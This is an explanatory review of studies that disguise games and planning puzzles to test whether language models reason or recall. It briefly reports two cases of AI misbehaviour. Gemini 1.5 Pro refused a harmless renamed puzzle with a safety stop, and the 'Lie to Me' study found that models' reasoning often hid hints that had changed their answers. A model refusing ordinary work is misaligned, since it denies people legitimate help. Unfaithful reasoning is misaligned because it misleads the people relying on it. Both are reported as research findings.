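In Go To Object, DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning contained about 34 expressions of doubt or correction, such as "wait" and "but", when the optimised names were harmless, and about four when they were harmful. The reasoning was about the same length in both cases. With the harmful names, the model may have checked its work less, or it may have understood the puzzle too poorly to notice mistakes.

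One failed attempt at Blocks World suggests the second explanation. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "Perhaps the objects are not what I think" and eventually submitted a plan it had already recognised as doubtful. Three of the names in that puzzle began with "improvisational", which would make them easy to confuse, like numbered placeholders. The names in a puzzle the model solved were just as strange but easier to tell apart, including "fragilebottles", "frostyaxe" and "ghazalfrogs".

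### Translating the names back

A model might fail a renamed puzzle because it cannot work out what the names stand for, or because it cannot plan while keeping track of them. To tell these causes apart, Obadinma and Zhu gave models the puzzles with optimised names, told them that someone had corrupted the names, and asked for sensible replacements. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each replacement matched the meaning of the original name. The researchers then rewrote the puzzles with the models' own replacements and had the same models solve them.

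In Go To Object, o4-mini found a suitable name 82% of the time, and its success rose from 0.60 to 0.98. DeepSeek-R1 also recovered most of the names, including those in maps it had failed on. The rules evidently gave both models enough information to interpret the puzzle, and they could solve it once they had interpreted it. They had difficulty interpreting and planning at the same time.

The results for Blocks World are weaker. DeepSeek-R1's success rose from 0.33 to 0.55 and o4-mini's from 0.40 to 0.64, still well below the 0.89 and 0.92 with the original names. Only about half of their replacements matched, and this figure is generous because five of the puzzle's 14 names belong to blocks, and the judge was told to accept any common object as a name for a block. If it accepted all five, each model recovered only about two of the nine names for moves and facts. The paper's conclusion that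 models understand the renamed puzzles when asked to interpret them is therefore much better supported for Go To Object than for Blocks World.

Other work confirms that models can often infer a relation's name from how the rules use it. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) gave models logical rules in which some relations had no name. In a set of rules about family relationships, OpenAI's GPT models and Cohere's Command R+ named every relation correctly, while a Llama model named only two correctly. Some arithmetic rules were harder, and only two of the models, both from OpenAI, recognised the greatest common divisor and the least common multiple.

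Success after translation is ambiguous evidence of generalisation. A model that turns "fragilebottles" back into "on" has worked out something from the rules, but it can then draw on whatever it remembers about stacking blocks. The translation test shows why a model failed under the new names, but it cannot show that the model would have solved the puzzle without relying on memory.

### One name map is one sample

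The clearest evidence that individual names matter comes from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026). They gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, the same 300 Blocks World puzzles under 15 name maps. The model solved 96% of the puzzles with their original names. With new names, it solved between 5% and 47%, depending on the map. With 300 puzzles, chance would typically move each score by at most three percentage points, so nearly all of this spread must come from the names.

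QwQ-32B did worst when the new names formed a consistent story, such as a court case or a year of gardening, or came in natural pairs such as "plant" and "harvest". It did better with abstract philosophical terms and with unrelated words. Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that related words are harder to separate from their ordinary meanings. An evaluator who chose names on a single theme to make a renamed game more readable could therefore accidentally make it much harder.

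A further experiment supports this explanation. A model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. When the researchers mixed random noise into the numbers for the new names in the early layers, QwQ-32B solved slightly more puzzles on average. Noise contains no information about Blocks World, so it probably helped by weakening the names' misleading meanings.

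One of the 15 maps used random strings, but QwQ-32B still explicitly recognised the puzzle as Blocks World. It translated the strings directly into the usual moves, using about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of its typical 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers did not see the model recognise the puzzle under any other map. They suspect that its training data contained a version of the puzzle with scrambled names.

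Świechowski and colleagues used only one map of each kind, with the same map for every game, so their averages cannot separate the effect of dictionary words in general from the effect of the particular words on their list. The strict scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro in individual games show why this matters:

| Game | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
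| Large tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checkers | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Three-player Pac-Man | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Cittaceot | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Reversi | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Random strings were the best replacement in checkers, placeholders in Pac-Man and dictionary words in Cittaceot. With only 20 trials for each score, a difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance, but some of these gaps are far larger.

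The score of zero for Reversi is especially suspicious. The collection includes two other versions of the game, both called Othello. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.05 on each with dictionary words, but 0.65 and 0.45 with random strings. The three descriptions probably have many names in common, and the shared map would have given those names the same replacements in each game. One or two unlucky words could therefore have lowered all three scores. If so, a second list of dictionary words might have produced quite different results.

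The paper's significance tests do not cover this uncertainty, because each kind of name had only one map. The tests compare scores across 35 games, so they indicate whether a difference is likely to hold for other games with the same names, but not whether it would hold for other names. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing new labels for every game, so that a lucky or unlucky label affected only one result. Averaging over several maps serves the same purpose. A score from a single map, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.523 with dictionary words, applies only to the names in that map.

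## Rewriting a game as an equivalent one, and whether models recognise it

Renaming a game doesn't change its layout, so a model can still recognise tic-tac-toe from its grid. To hide the grid too, an evaluator can look for an equivalent game, which looks different but has matching positions and moves. For example, the best-known equivalent of tic-tac-toe has no board.

### Tic-tac-toe without a grid

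Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and each number can be claimed only once. The first player to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. If the numbers run out first, the game is a draw.

The connection with tic-tac-toe appears when the numbers are in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum:

```
2  7  6
9  5  1
4  3  8
```

The games match because the eight lines in the square are the only sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 that sum to 15: 1+5+9, 1+6+8, 2+4+9, 2+5+8, 2+6+7, 3+4+8, 3+5+7 and 4+5+6. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking its cell, and holding three numbers that sum to 15 is the same as completing a line.

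Tic-tac-toe tactics carry over too. Suppose Ann claims 5, Ben claims 7 and Ann claims 2. Ann could now win with 8, so Ben claims it. Ann then claims 4, so she can win with either 6 (4+5+6) or 9 (2+4+9). Ben cannot block both, and he has no winning move with 7 and 8. On the square, Ann has an ordinary tic-tac-toe fork, holding the centre and the two left corners.

A model may have read about this number game, so an evaluator can disguise it further by adding 5 to every number. Players now choose from 6 to 14, and the target rises to 30 because each of the three numbers has grown by 5:

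```
 7  12  11
14  10   6
 9   8  13
```

A story can also hide the original number game. In one version, two players each want to cross a river of width 15 in three jumps. They take turns claiming jump lengths from 1 to 9, and a player wins by claiming three lengths that add up to exactly 15.

Tic-tac-toe also has equivalents without a grid or numbers. Cut the Knot's *The Game of Jam* uses a map of nine roads and eight cities, and a player wins by taking every road through one city. The roads correspond to the nine squares of tic-tac-toe and the cities to its eight winning lines.

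Equivalent games can differ greatly in how easy they are to play. Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, had 90 students play versions of tic-tac-toe against a computer until they drew ten games in a row. Students who started with the number game took longer to learn to draw than those who started with a grid. The four corners of a grid are visibly alike, but nothing about the equivalent numbers, 2, 4, 6 and 8, shows that they play the same role. People also tend to pick large numbers, which doesn't help them draw.

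### Nine models against a perfect opponent

In experiments published in August 2026, Rada and Lisý tested nine models on ordinary tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions. The mildest disguise kept the grid but replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. The others were the number game, the add-5 version and the river crossing. Each model played 100 games of each version, half of them as first player, against a program that always played an optimal move, chosen at random if there were several.

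The score is the share of the model's moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every legal move is optimal. For example, the first move of tic-tac-toe does not count, because all nine squares lead to a draw with best play. Positions the model has already lost do not count either, because every move in them loses. Against a perfect opponent a lost position stays lost, so a model can make at most one counted mistake per game.

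This makes the scores look better than the actual play. GPT-5 nano scored 0.880 on ordinary tic-tac-toe over about 200 counted moves, so it made roughly 24 mistakes. That matches the 24 games out of 100 that it failed to draw, two of them because of illegal moves.

| Model | Ordinary game | New marks | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.844 |
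| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.703 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.779 | 0.835 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.953 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.949 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.981 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
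| GLM-5.2 | 0.957 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 0.959 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro played optimally in every version. New marks changed no model's score by more than 0.025. Zhang's students found the number game very hard, but surprisingly, seven models did better on it than on the ordinary game, and the other two did equally well on both.

Rada and Lisý attribute this to the fame of the magic square, which probably appeared in the models' training data. The number game is also well known, under names such as Number Scrabble and Pick15, and people have written about it since the 1960s. An evaluator who uses it may only be replacing one familiar game with another.

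Fame probably isn't the whole explanation, because Flash Lite, GPT-5 mini, Qwen and GPT-5.4 kept all or most of their improvement when the numbers ran from 6 to 14. Sums may be easier for a model that reads text, because it can check whether three numbers make 15 without working out which squares of a written grid lie on the same diagonal.

Adding 5 caused two of the four largest drops, lowering GPT-5 nano's score from 0.880 to 0.785 and GPT-OSS's from 0.901 to 0.779. The river crossing caused the other two, lowering Flash Lite's score from 0.956 to 0.703 and Qwen's from 0.949 to 0.721. Judging by its score, Flash Lite lost more than half of its river games.

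Performance was largely unchanged for most models, but averaged over all nine, mistakes rose from about 5% of counted moves in the ordinary game to 11% in the river crossing. Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged and the drops in performance as idiosyncratic, since no disguise hurt every model. This understates the effect of the story.

Flash Lite and Qwen may have misunderstood the story. Crossing in three jumps could suggest that only a player's first three lengths count, when any three of the lengths a player has claimed can win. A model that made this mistake would stop looking for threats too early. Reading the models' losing moves would show whether they made this mistake.

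A story can also affect what a model tries to achieve. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With the same payoffs, GPT-4 never cooperated when the story was a business meeting and cooperated about 99% of the time when it was a conversation between friends. These figures are approximate because the researchers read them off published charts. In the river crossing, both players clearly want to win, so the mistakes there are more likely to come from misreading the rules.

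### More tokens for the same move

Every model wrote more on average when the game was disguised. Flash Lite produced about 2,200 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe, 4,500 in the number game, 5,800 in the number game with each number raised by 5, and 8,800 in the river crossing. Across the nine models, the river crossing took between 1.5 and 4.4 times as many tokens as the ordinary game. Most of these tokens are reasoning, since the move takes only a few.

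Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never made a counted mistake, used about 2,200 tokens on the disguised game, up from about 900. The disguise made the game harder for it, even though its scores stayed perfect.

The extra reasoning may have prevented larger drops in the scores. When Rada and Lisý varied the reasoning effort on ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 0.731 at the lowest setting to 0.880 at the highest, while its output grew from about 1,100 tokens per move to 7,200. In the disguised games, every model with a reasoning-effort setting used the highest one. Disguises might lower scores more if reasoning were tightly limited.

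### Nim with light bulbs and an escape

Rada and Lisý ran the same kind of test on Nim. Players take turns removing any number of stones from a single pile, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. The game starts with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones.

Unlike tic-tac-toe, Nim has a short formula for perfect play. Write each pile in binary:

```
1 = 001
3 = 011
5 = 101
7 = 111
```

The Nim-sum has a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s, and a 0 under every other column. Here the columns contain two, two and four 1s, so the Nim-sum is zero. A player who must move when the Nim-sum is zero will lose to a perfect opponent, because every move makes it non-zero and the opponent can always make it zero again. If the first player removes the whole pile of 7, for instance, the second can cut the pile of 5 to 2, which leaves 1, 3 and 2. The rule changes near the end of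 the game, when a player whose move leaves only single-stone piles should leave an odd number of them.

The first disguised version replaces the piles with four light bulbs that players dim, and whoever switches off the last one loses. In the second, players add stones until each pile reaches a target size, and whoever completes the last pile loses. The third is a story about four characters fleeing a danger advancing from the left. Players move the characters towards the right edge of a grid, and whoever helps the last one escape loses.

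The light-bulb and escape-story versions had little effect on most models. The version that involved adding stones caused the most trouble. The table compares that version with ordinary Nim and includes the share of reasoning traces that mentioned Nim by name.

| Model | Optimal moves, removing stones | Optimal moves, adding stones | Traces naming Nim, adding stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.955 | 0.979 | 95.6% |
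| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.954 | 93.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.980 | 0.917 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.993 | 0.961 | 89.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 71.3% |

Only half of the 100 games contribute to these scores, because the first player starts in a lost position and none of a model's moves count when it goes first against a perfect opponent. GPT-OSS lost three of the 50 ordinary games it could have won. Judging by its score of 0.917, it lost about 11 of the 50 it could have won when players added stones.

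GPT-OSS recognised the game, since it named Nim in almost every trace, but it may have had trouble applying the formula. In the adding version, the Nim-sum must be calculated from the number of stones still missing from each pile, and a model that used the number already there would often choose the wrong move. GPT-OSS wrote about 15% fewer tokens per move than in ordinary Nim, so it does not seem to have detected that this version needed more care.

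### Counting the traces that name the game

People can fail to recognise a game they already know when it is disguised. *A Math Circle in Third Grade* (2026) describes nine-year-olds who had played both Nim and Chodniczek, a board game equivalent to two-pile Nim. Moving left on the board corresponds to taking from one pile, and moving up to taking from the other. When asked which game Chodniczek resembled, the children did not know. After their teachers wrote matching moves from the two games side by side, the children saw the connection and could transfer the winning strategy.

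To find out how often models made such a connection, Rada and Lisý looked for the original game's name in summaries of the models' reasoning. The recognition rate is the share of traces that contain it, out of roughly 400 for each model and version. For tic-tac-toe, the rates were:

| Model | New marks | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83.0% | 93.1% | 42.4% | 48.2% |
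| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.8% | 92.2% | 25.6% | 18.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.4% | 95.1% | 53.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.4% | 58.8% | 58.1% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1% | 83.1% | 41.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 63.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4% | 58.0% | 43.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6% | 99.3% | 82.7% | 97.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 91.0% | 27.7% | 76.4% |

Rada and Lisý treat these rates as lower bounds, because a model can recognise a game without naming it. GPT-5 mini's results show that the true rates can be much higher. It named tic-tac-toe in 36.4% of traces when only the marks had changed, but in 85.9% for the river crossing. A model that can recognise tic-tac-toe in a story about jumping across a river can surely recognise it on a three-by-three grid. It probably named the game less often on the grid because it could read the board directly, and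 more often in the river crossing because translating the story back into a grid helped it choose a move.

The rate therefore depends partly on how useful the name is, which may also explain why the rates for Nim are so high. A model that works out a Nim-sum will usually write the word "Nim", whereas a model can block a line in tic-tac-toe without naming the game.

Reasoning traces also leave out things that influence an answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average. GPT-OSS 120B, which also played in the tic-tac-toe experiments, acknowledged the hint 84.9% of the time overall, but only 16.7% of the time when the hint was a false claim about its own earlier answer. A summary of the reasoning may leave out even more.

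A model may also name the original problem in its trace without relying on it. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, rewrote classic optimisation problems as everyday stories, such as planning parties where nobody meets an ex. They also made versions that reversed a rule of the original problem. DeepSeek-R1 named the original in 69% of its traces for these versions, often to point out that the new problem was different. A search for names would count those traces as recognition.

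Young found a similar gap between mentioning a hint and depending on it. A method that began with a keyword search put the average acknowledgement rate at 82.6%, while a model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint put it at 69.7%. Counting how often a model names the original game therefore gives a lower bound on how often it recognises the game, but can overstate how often it uses what it remembers.

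Evaluators could ask a model whether it recognises the game, although the question may itself prompt the connection. In *Can Large Language Models Create New Knowledge for Spatial Reasoning Tasks?* (2024), researchers gave Claude 3 and Bing Copilot a description of a game that a mathematical theorem relates to Nim. Both identified it as Nim, but only Claude correctly worked out who would win, and Copilot's proposed strategy failed in general. In Duchnowski's experiments, models likewise usually did worse on a story than on the textbook version, even when told which textbook problem the story resembled.

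Researchers can also examine a model's internals, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did with renamed planning puzzles, but commercial developers rarely give the access this requires.

### Good play without the name

Rada and Lisý conclude from these results that the disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall, because a model that recognises tic-tac-toe can still use memorised strategies. But they also argue that models which play well without recognising the game must be reasoning about the position.

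The first conclusion is hard to dispute. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in at least 82.7% of its traces for every version, so its perfect scores are little evidence of how it would play if it had never encountered the game.

Flash Lite provides the best evidence for the second, because it evidently did not need to write "tic-tac-toe" to play well. In the add-5 version, it named the game in only about a quarter of its traces, yet 99.1% of its counted moves were optimal. The published figures imply about 210 counted moves with two mistakes, and about 115 traces containing the name. Even if all 115 traces belonged to counted moves, almost 100 counted moves had traces without the name, and at least 98% of those moves were optimal.

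It is less certain whether the model needed to recognise anything. A trace that mentioned a magic square or Number Scrabble would not count as naming tic-tac-toe, but the model could still draw on what it had read about them. A model that subtracted 5 from every number would recover the well-known game, where the usual advice is to start with 5. Searching the traces for these other names, and for signs that the model had drawn a grid, would make the evidence much stronger.

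Good play here also requires only fairly modest reasoning. A model can avoid many losses by checking whether the opponent needs just one more number to reach the target, and claiming that number first. A model that works this out from the sums is still generalising, but the game takes much less planning than one like chess.

In the river crossing, Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 18.9% of its traces and made a mistake in about 30% of its counted moves. It could have played perfectly whenever it named the game and got only about half of its other moves right, or it could have played no better with the name than without it. To find out which, an evaluator has to match each trace to its move and compare the recognised moves with the unrecognised ones. The published rates don't allow this, partly because the recognition rate includes every move and the playing score leaves many out.

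In the river crossing, models that named tic-tac-toe more often also tended to play better, with a correlation of about 0.87 across the nine models. In the add-5 version, the correlation was only about 0.10. Recognising the game may have helped in the river crossing because it gave models a clear board to think about, or stronger models may have been better at both recognising the game and playing it.

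Rada and Lisý also use Flash Lite to argue that faulty memory does not explain models' mistakes. They reason that if it did, models should play worse when they no longer recognise the game. This argument overlooks the possibility that a model changes its method. Flash Lite made more mistakes in ordinary tic-tac-toe than in the add-5 version, where it wrote more than twice as much per move. It may have played the familiar game too quickly from memory and calculated more carefully when the numbers looked strange.

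GPT-OSS's results also hint that memory plays some part in the ordinary game. It drew 80 of its 100 games against the perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker search program, mainly because its illegal or unreadable moves rose from eight to 23. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker program's mistakes led to positions that were rare in the training data. If so, GPT-OSS relied partly on familiar positions even in a game small enough to work out from the rules.

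## Renamed planning puzzles from 2022 to 2026

Strong models play tic-tac-toe and small games of Nim almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a disguise to lower their scores. Planning puzzles, in which a model has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, can be much harder. They have no opponent, and an evaluator can make them harder by adding objects.

These puzzles also have the longest record of tests using renamed versions. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a collection of puzzles in original and renamed versions. Later studies have reused or extended the collection, so the effect of renaming can be compared across several generations of models.

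A program called VAL marks each plan automatically. It checks that the rules allow each action in turn and that the final position meets the goal. It accepts any plan that works, so evaluators need no list of correct answers.

### Blocksworld and its rules

Blocksworld, also spelled Blocks World, is a block-stacking puzzle. A single hand moves blocks between the stacks and the table, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A typical goal is to get the orange block onto the blue one. Researchers call Blocksworld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban domains because each has a set of rules that covers any number of individual puzzles.

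Planners, the conventional programs that solve such puzzles, read them in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out the language for a planning competition that year. A domain file lists the possible relations between objects and the possible actions. A separate task file gives the objects, the starting position and the goal. This is the action for picking up a block from the table:

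```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))
```

The hand can pick up block `?b` only if the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. Afterwards the hand is holding the block, and those three conditions are no longer true. As with GDL, a conventional planner would find the same plans whatever names were used.

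### Mystery Blocksworld

Drew McDermott wrote a domain called Mystery for the 1998 competition to test whether the competing planners could handle any domain. It was a puzzle about vehicles delivering cargo with limited fuel, disguised by names that *AIPS Competitions*, a history of the early contests, describes as "semantically useless".

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to Blocksworld to see whether language models relied on the ordinary meanings of the words. Their Mystery Blocksworld uses real but misleading words:

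| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| on the table | planet |
| clear (nothing on top) | province |
| hand empty | harmony |
| holding | pain |
| on top of | craves |

Suppose object b craves object c, and the goal is for c to crave b. One solution is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. In the original terms, the hand lifts b off c, puts it on the table, picks up c and stacks it on b. The researchers also made a version with random strings of letters and digits.

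### GPT-4 in 2023

The main test has 600 Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks. With the rules in English and no solved example, GPT-4 solved 210 of them. It solved one with the misleading names and none with the random strings. Other ways of presenting the puzzles gave different results:

| Prompt | Original names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
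| English, one solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| English, one example with its reasoning | 214 | 54 | not tested |
| PDDL, no example | 106 | 3 | not tested |
| PDDL, one solved example | 75 | 17 | not tested |

*PlanBench* gives only the figures in the second row, 26 and 12, so they are not directly comparable with the 210 in the first row.

A solved example made almost no difference under the original names but helped a little under the misleading ones. An example that explained each step helped more, raising the number of puzzles solved from 26 to 54. That rise is larger than chance would normally produce, although the researchers say that this kind of prompt did not significantly improve performance. GPT-4 could evidently make some use of the renamed rules when an example showed how, but it still failed on 91% of the puzzles.

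Strict marking does not reject many nearly correct plans. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to a planner that repairs faulty ones. In ordinary Blocksworld, the planner needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from nothing. In Mystery Blocksworld, it needed 16.1 starting from GPT-4's plan, so the plan did not help.

GPT-4 still did far worse on the misleading puzzles when it was given feedback. The researchers took 50 puzzles from each version that GPT-4 had failed, told it what was wrong with each plan, and let it try again up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the ordinary puzzles but only five of the misleading ones.

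They concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change". They also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld puzzle each, and 39 solved it. The comparison would be more useful if people had also tried the renamed puzzles, because names like "attack" and "feast" might slow down a person who reasons well about blocks.

Results from still older models are weaker evidence about the effect of renaming. In a February 2023 draft of the same paper, Valmeekam and colleagues found that InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, solved seven of 600 puzzles with misleading names. It had solved only 41 with the original names, so its score could not fall much.

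### OpenAI's o1 in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested it on the same 600 puzzles without a solved example:

| Names | Puzzles solved | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 587 (97.8%) | 40 seconds |
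| Misleading | 317 (52.8%) | 83 seconds |
| Random strings | 224 (37.3%) | 111 seconds |

No earlier model had come close on the renamed puzzles. Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the ordinary models on the original names, solved 376 puzzles with the original names but only five with the misleading ones. Claude 3 Opus went from 356 to zero. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer the misleading version and instead returned a safety stop for possible dangerous content. Words such as "attack" and "pain" probably triggered the stop, a risk that renaming with random strings avoids.

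The misleading names had been public for more than a year, so the researchers made a new set of random strings in case o1-preview had seen the old names in training. Its 224 solutions with the new strings cannot come from remembering the published name map. The fall from 317 to 224 does not show how much that map had helped, because random strings may be harder to work with than words, and the researchers also describe a change to the prompt's format.

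In another run with random strings, o1-preview wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable puzzles impossible, which it never did under the original names. It also struggled with larger puzzles with the original names, solving only 26 of 110 that each needed at least 20 steps.

### Supplying the translation

Valmeekam and colleagues also told GPT-4 in the prompt what the renamed terms in Mystery Blocksworld meant. For example, "harmony" meant an empty hand and "attack" meant picking up a block. They suggested that GPT-4 translate the puzzle into ordinary Blocksworld terms, solve it and translate the plan back.

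The researchers argued that language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 could solve about a third of the puzzles in their ordinary form. If it could combine the two abilities, translation should have closed most of the gap between the ordinary and renamed puzzles, but GPT-4 solved only 10% of the renamed ones.

This is good evidence that unknown meanings were not GPT-4's only problem. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the model had to translate the puzzle, plan and translate the answer back without a mistake. It would also have scored low if it had ignored the key and planned with the strange words. Obadinma and Zhu later avoided this difficulty by rewriting the puzzles with the translated names before asking for a plan.

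### Blocksworld answers to a renamed puzzle

A model trained specifically on planning puzzles can depend even more on the names used in them. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 puzzles from each of eight domains, including Blocksworld. The model then solved 98.5% of new Blocksworld puzzles of similar length, but no Blocksworld puzzles with the misleading names.

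The model wrote plans using the old actions instead of the new vocabulary, such as "put down object 1", although the puzzle had no such action or object. It did this even when the researchers supplied the first step of the plan in the new vocabulary. The plans often made sense as Blocksworld plans, but their blocks did not match the objects in the question.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised Blocksworld despite the changed names and then relied on what it had learned. Even if it did, recognising the puzzle did not help, because the model could not apply the plans it remembered to the renamed version.

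The model had more trouble with new names than with new rules. The researchers tested it on two domains that were missing from the training puzzles but kept their ordinary names. After they shuffled the order of the rules in the training examples, 75.5% of the model's plans for these domains contained only legal moves, though none reached the goal. On renamed versions of Blocksworld and a delivery domain, none of its plans was legal, although the rules were familiar.

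The training may have caused much of the problem, because thousands of Blocksworld puzzles with identical rules do little to teach a model to read the rules each time. The result is a clear case of memorisation, but only in one small, heavily specialised model.

### 360 new tasks in eight domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp made the most extensive comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026). They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so no model could have memorised the solutions. The tasks were far larger than those in *PlanBench*. The biggest Blocksworld puzzle had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

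Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects. Three conventional planners tried the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each.

| Solver | Original names | Random strings | Change |
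|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planner | 234 | 234 | none |

With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any planner, and it nearly matched the best planner when random strings replaced those names. The planners used a tiny fraction of the computing power, but they are specialised programs that experts have refined for decades.

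A model's ability to plan is partly separate from its sensitivity to names, so a test that uses only the original names can miss differences between models. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. With the names changed, Gemini solved 19 fewer and DeepSeek solved 64 fewer.

Small changes in these totals mean little, because each model tried each task only once. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, solved ten more tasks in one domain with random strings than with the original names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall loss of 14 tasks could be partly due to chance, but the losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large for chance to explain.

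As in the disguised games of tic-tac-toe, the score understates how much harder renaming made the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may have caused some of its failures.

### The domains that Gemini recognised

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces to see whether it identified the domain behind the random strings. It consistently did so for Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile (robots painting a pattern on floor tiles) and Transport (vehicles delivering packages). It never did for Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies), Miconic (a lift carrying passengers), Rovers (planetary rovers collecting samples) or Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts).

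The table shows how many tasks three of the models solved, out of 45 in each domain, with the original names and then with random strings. Only Gemini's traces determine the grouping.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 |
| Floortile | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 |
| Sokoban | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 |
| Transport | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 |
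| **Total where Gemini recognised the domain** | **104 → 97** | **73 → 43** | **50 → 12** |
| Childsnack | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 |
| Miconic | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 |
| Rovers | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 |
| Spanner | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 |
| **Total where it did not** | **141 → 134** | **132 → 109** | **107 → 81** |

Gemini lost seven tasks where it recognised the domain and seven where it did not. If it had relied on recognition, it should have lost far more in the second group. Corrêa and colleagues reasonably conclude that its planning ability is more than recall of familiar domains.

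GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the four domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the rest, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. These four domains therefore seem harder to handle without their names. Gemini might have lost more than seven tasks there if it had not recognised them, but the totals would not show that benefit.

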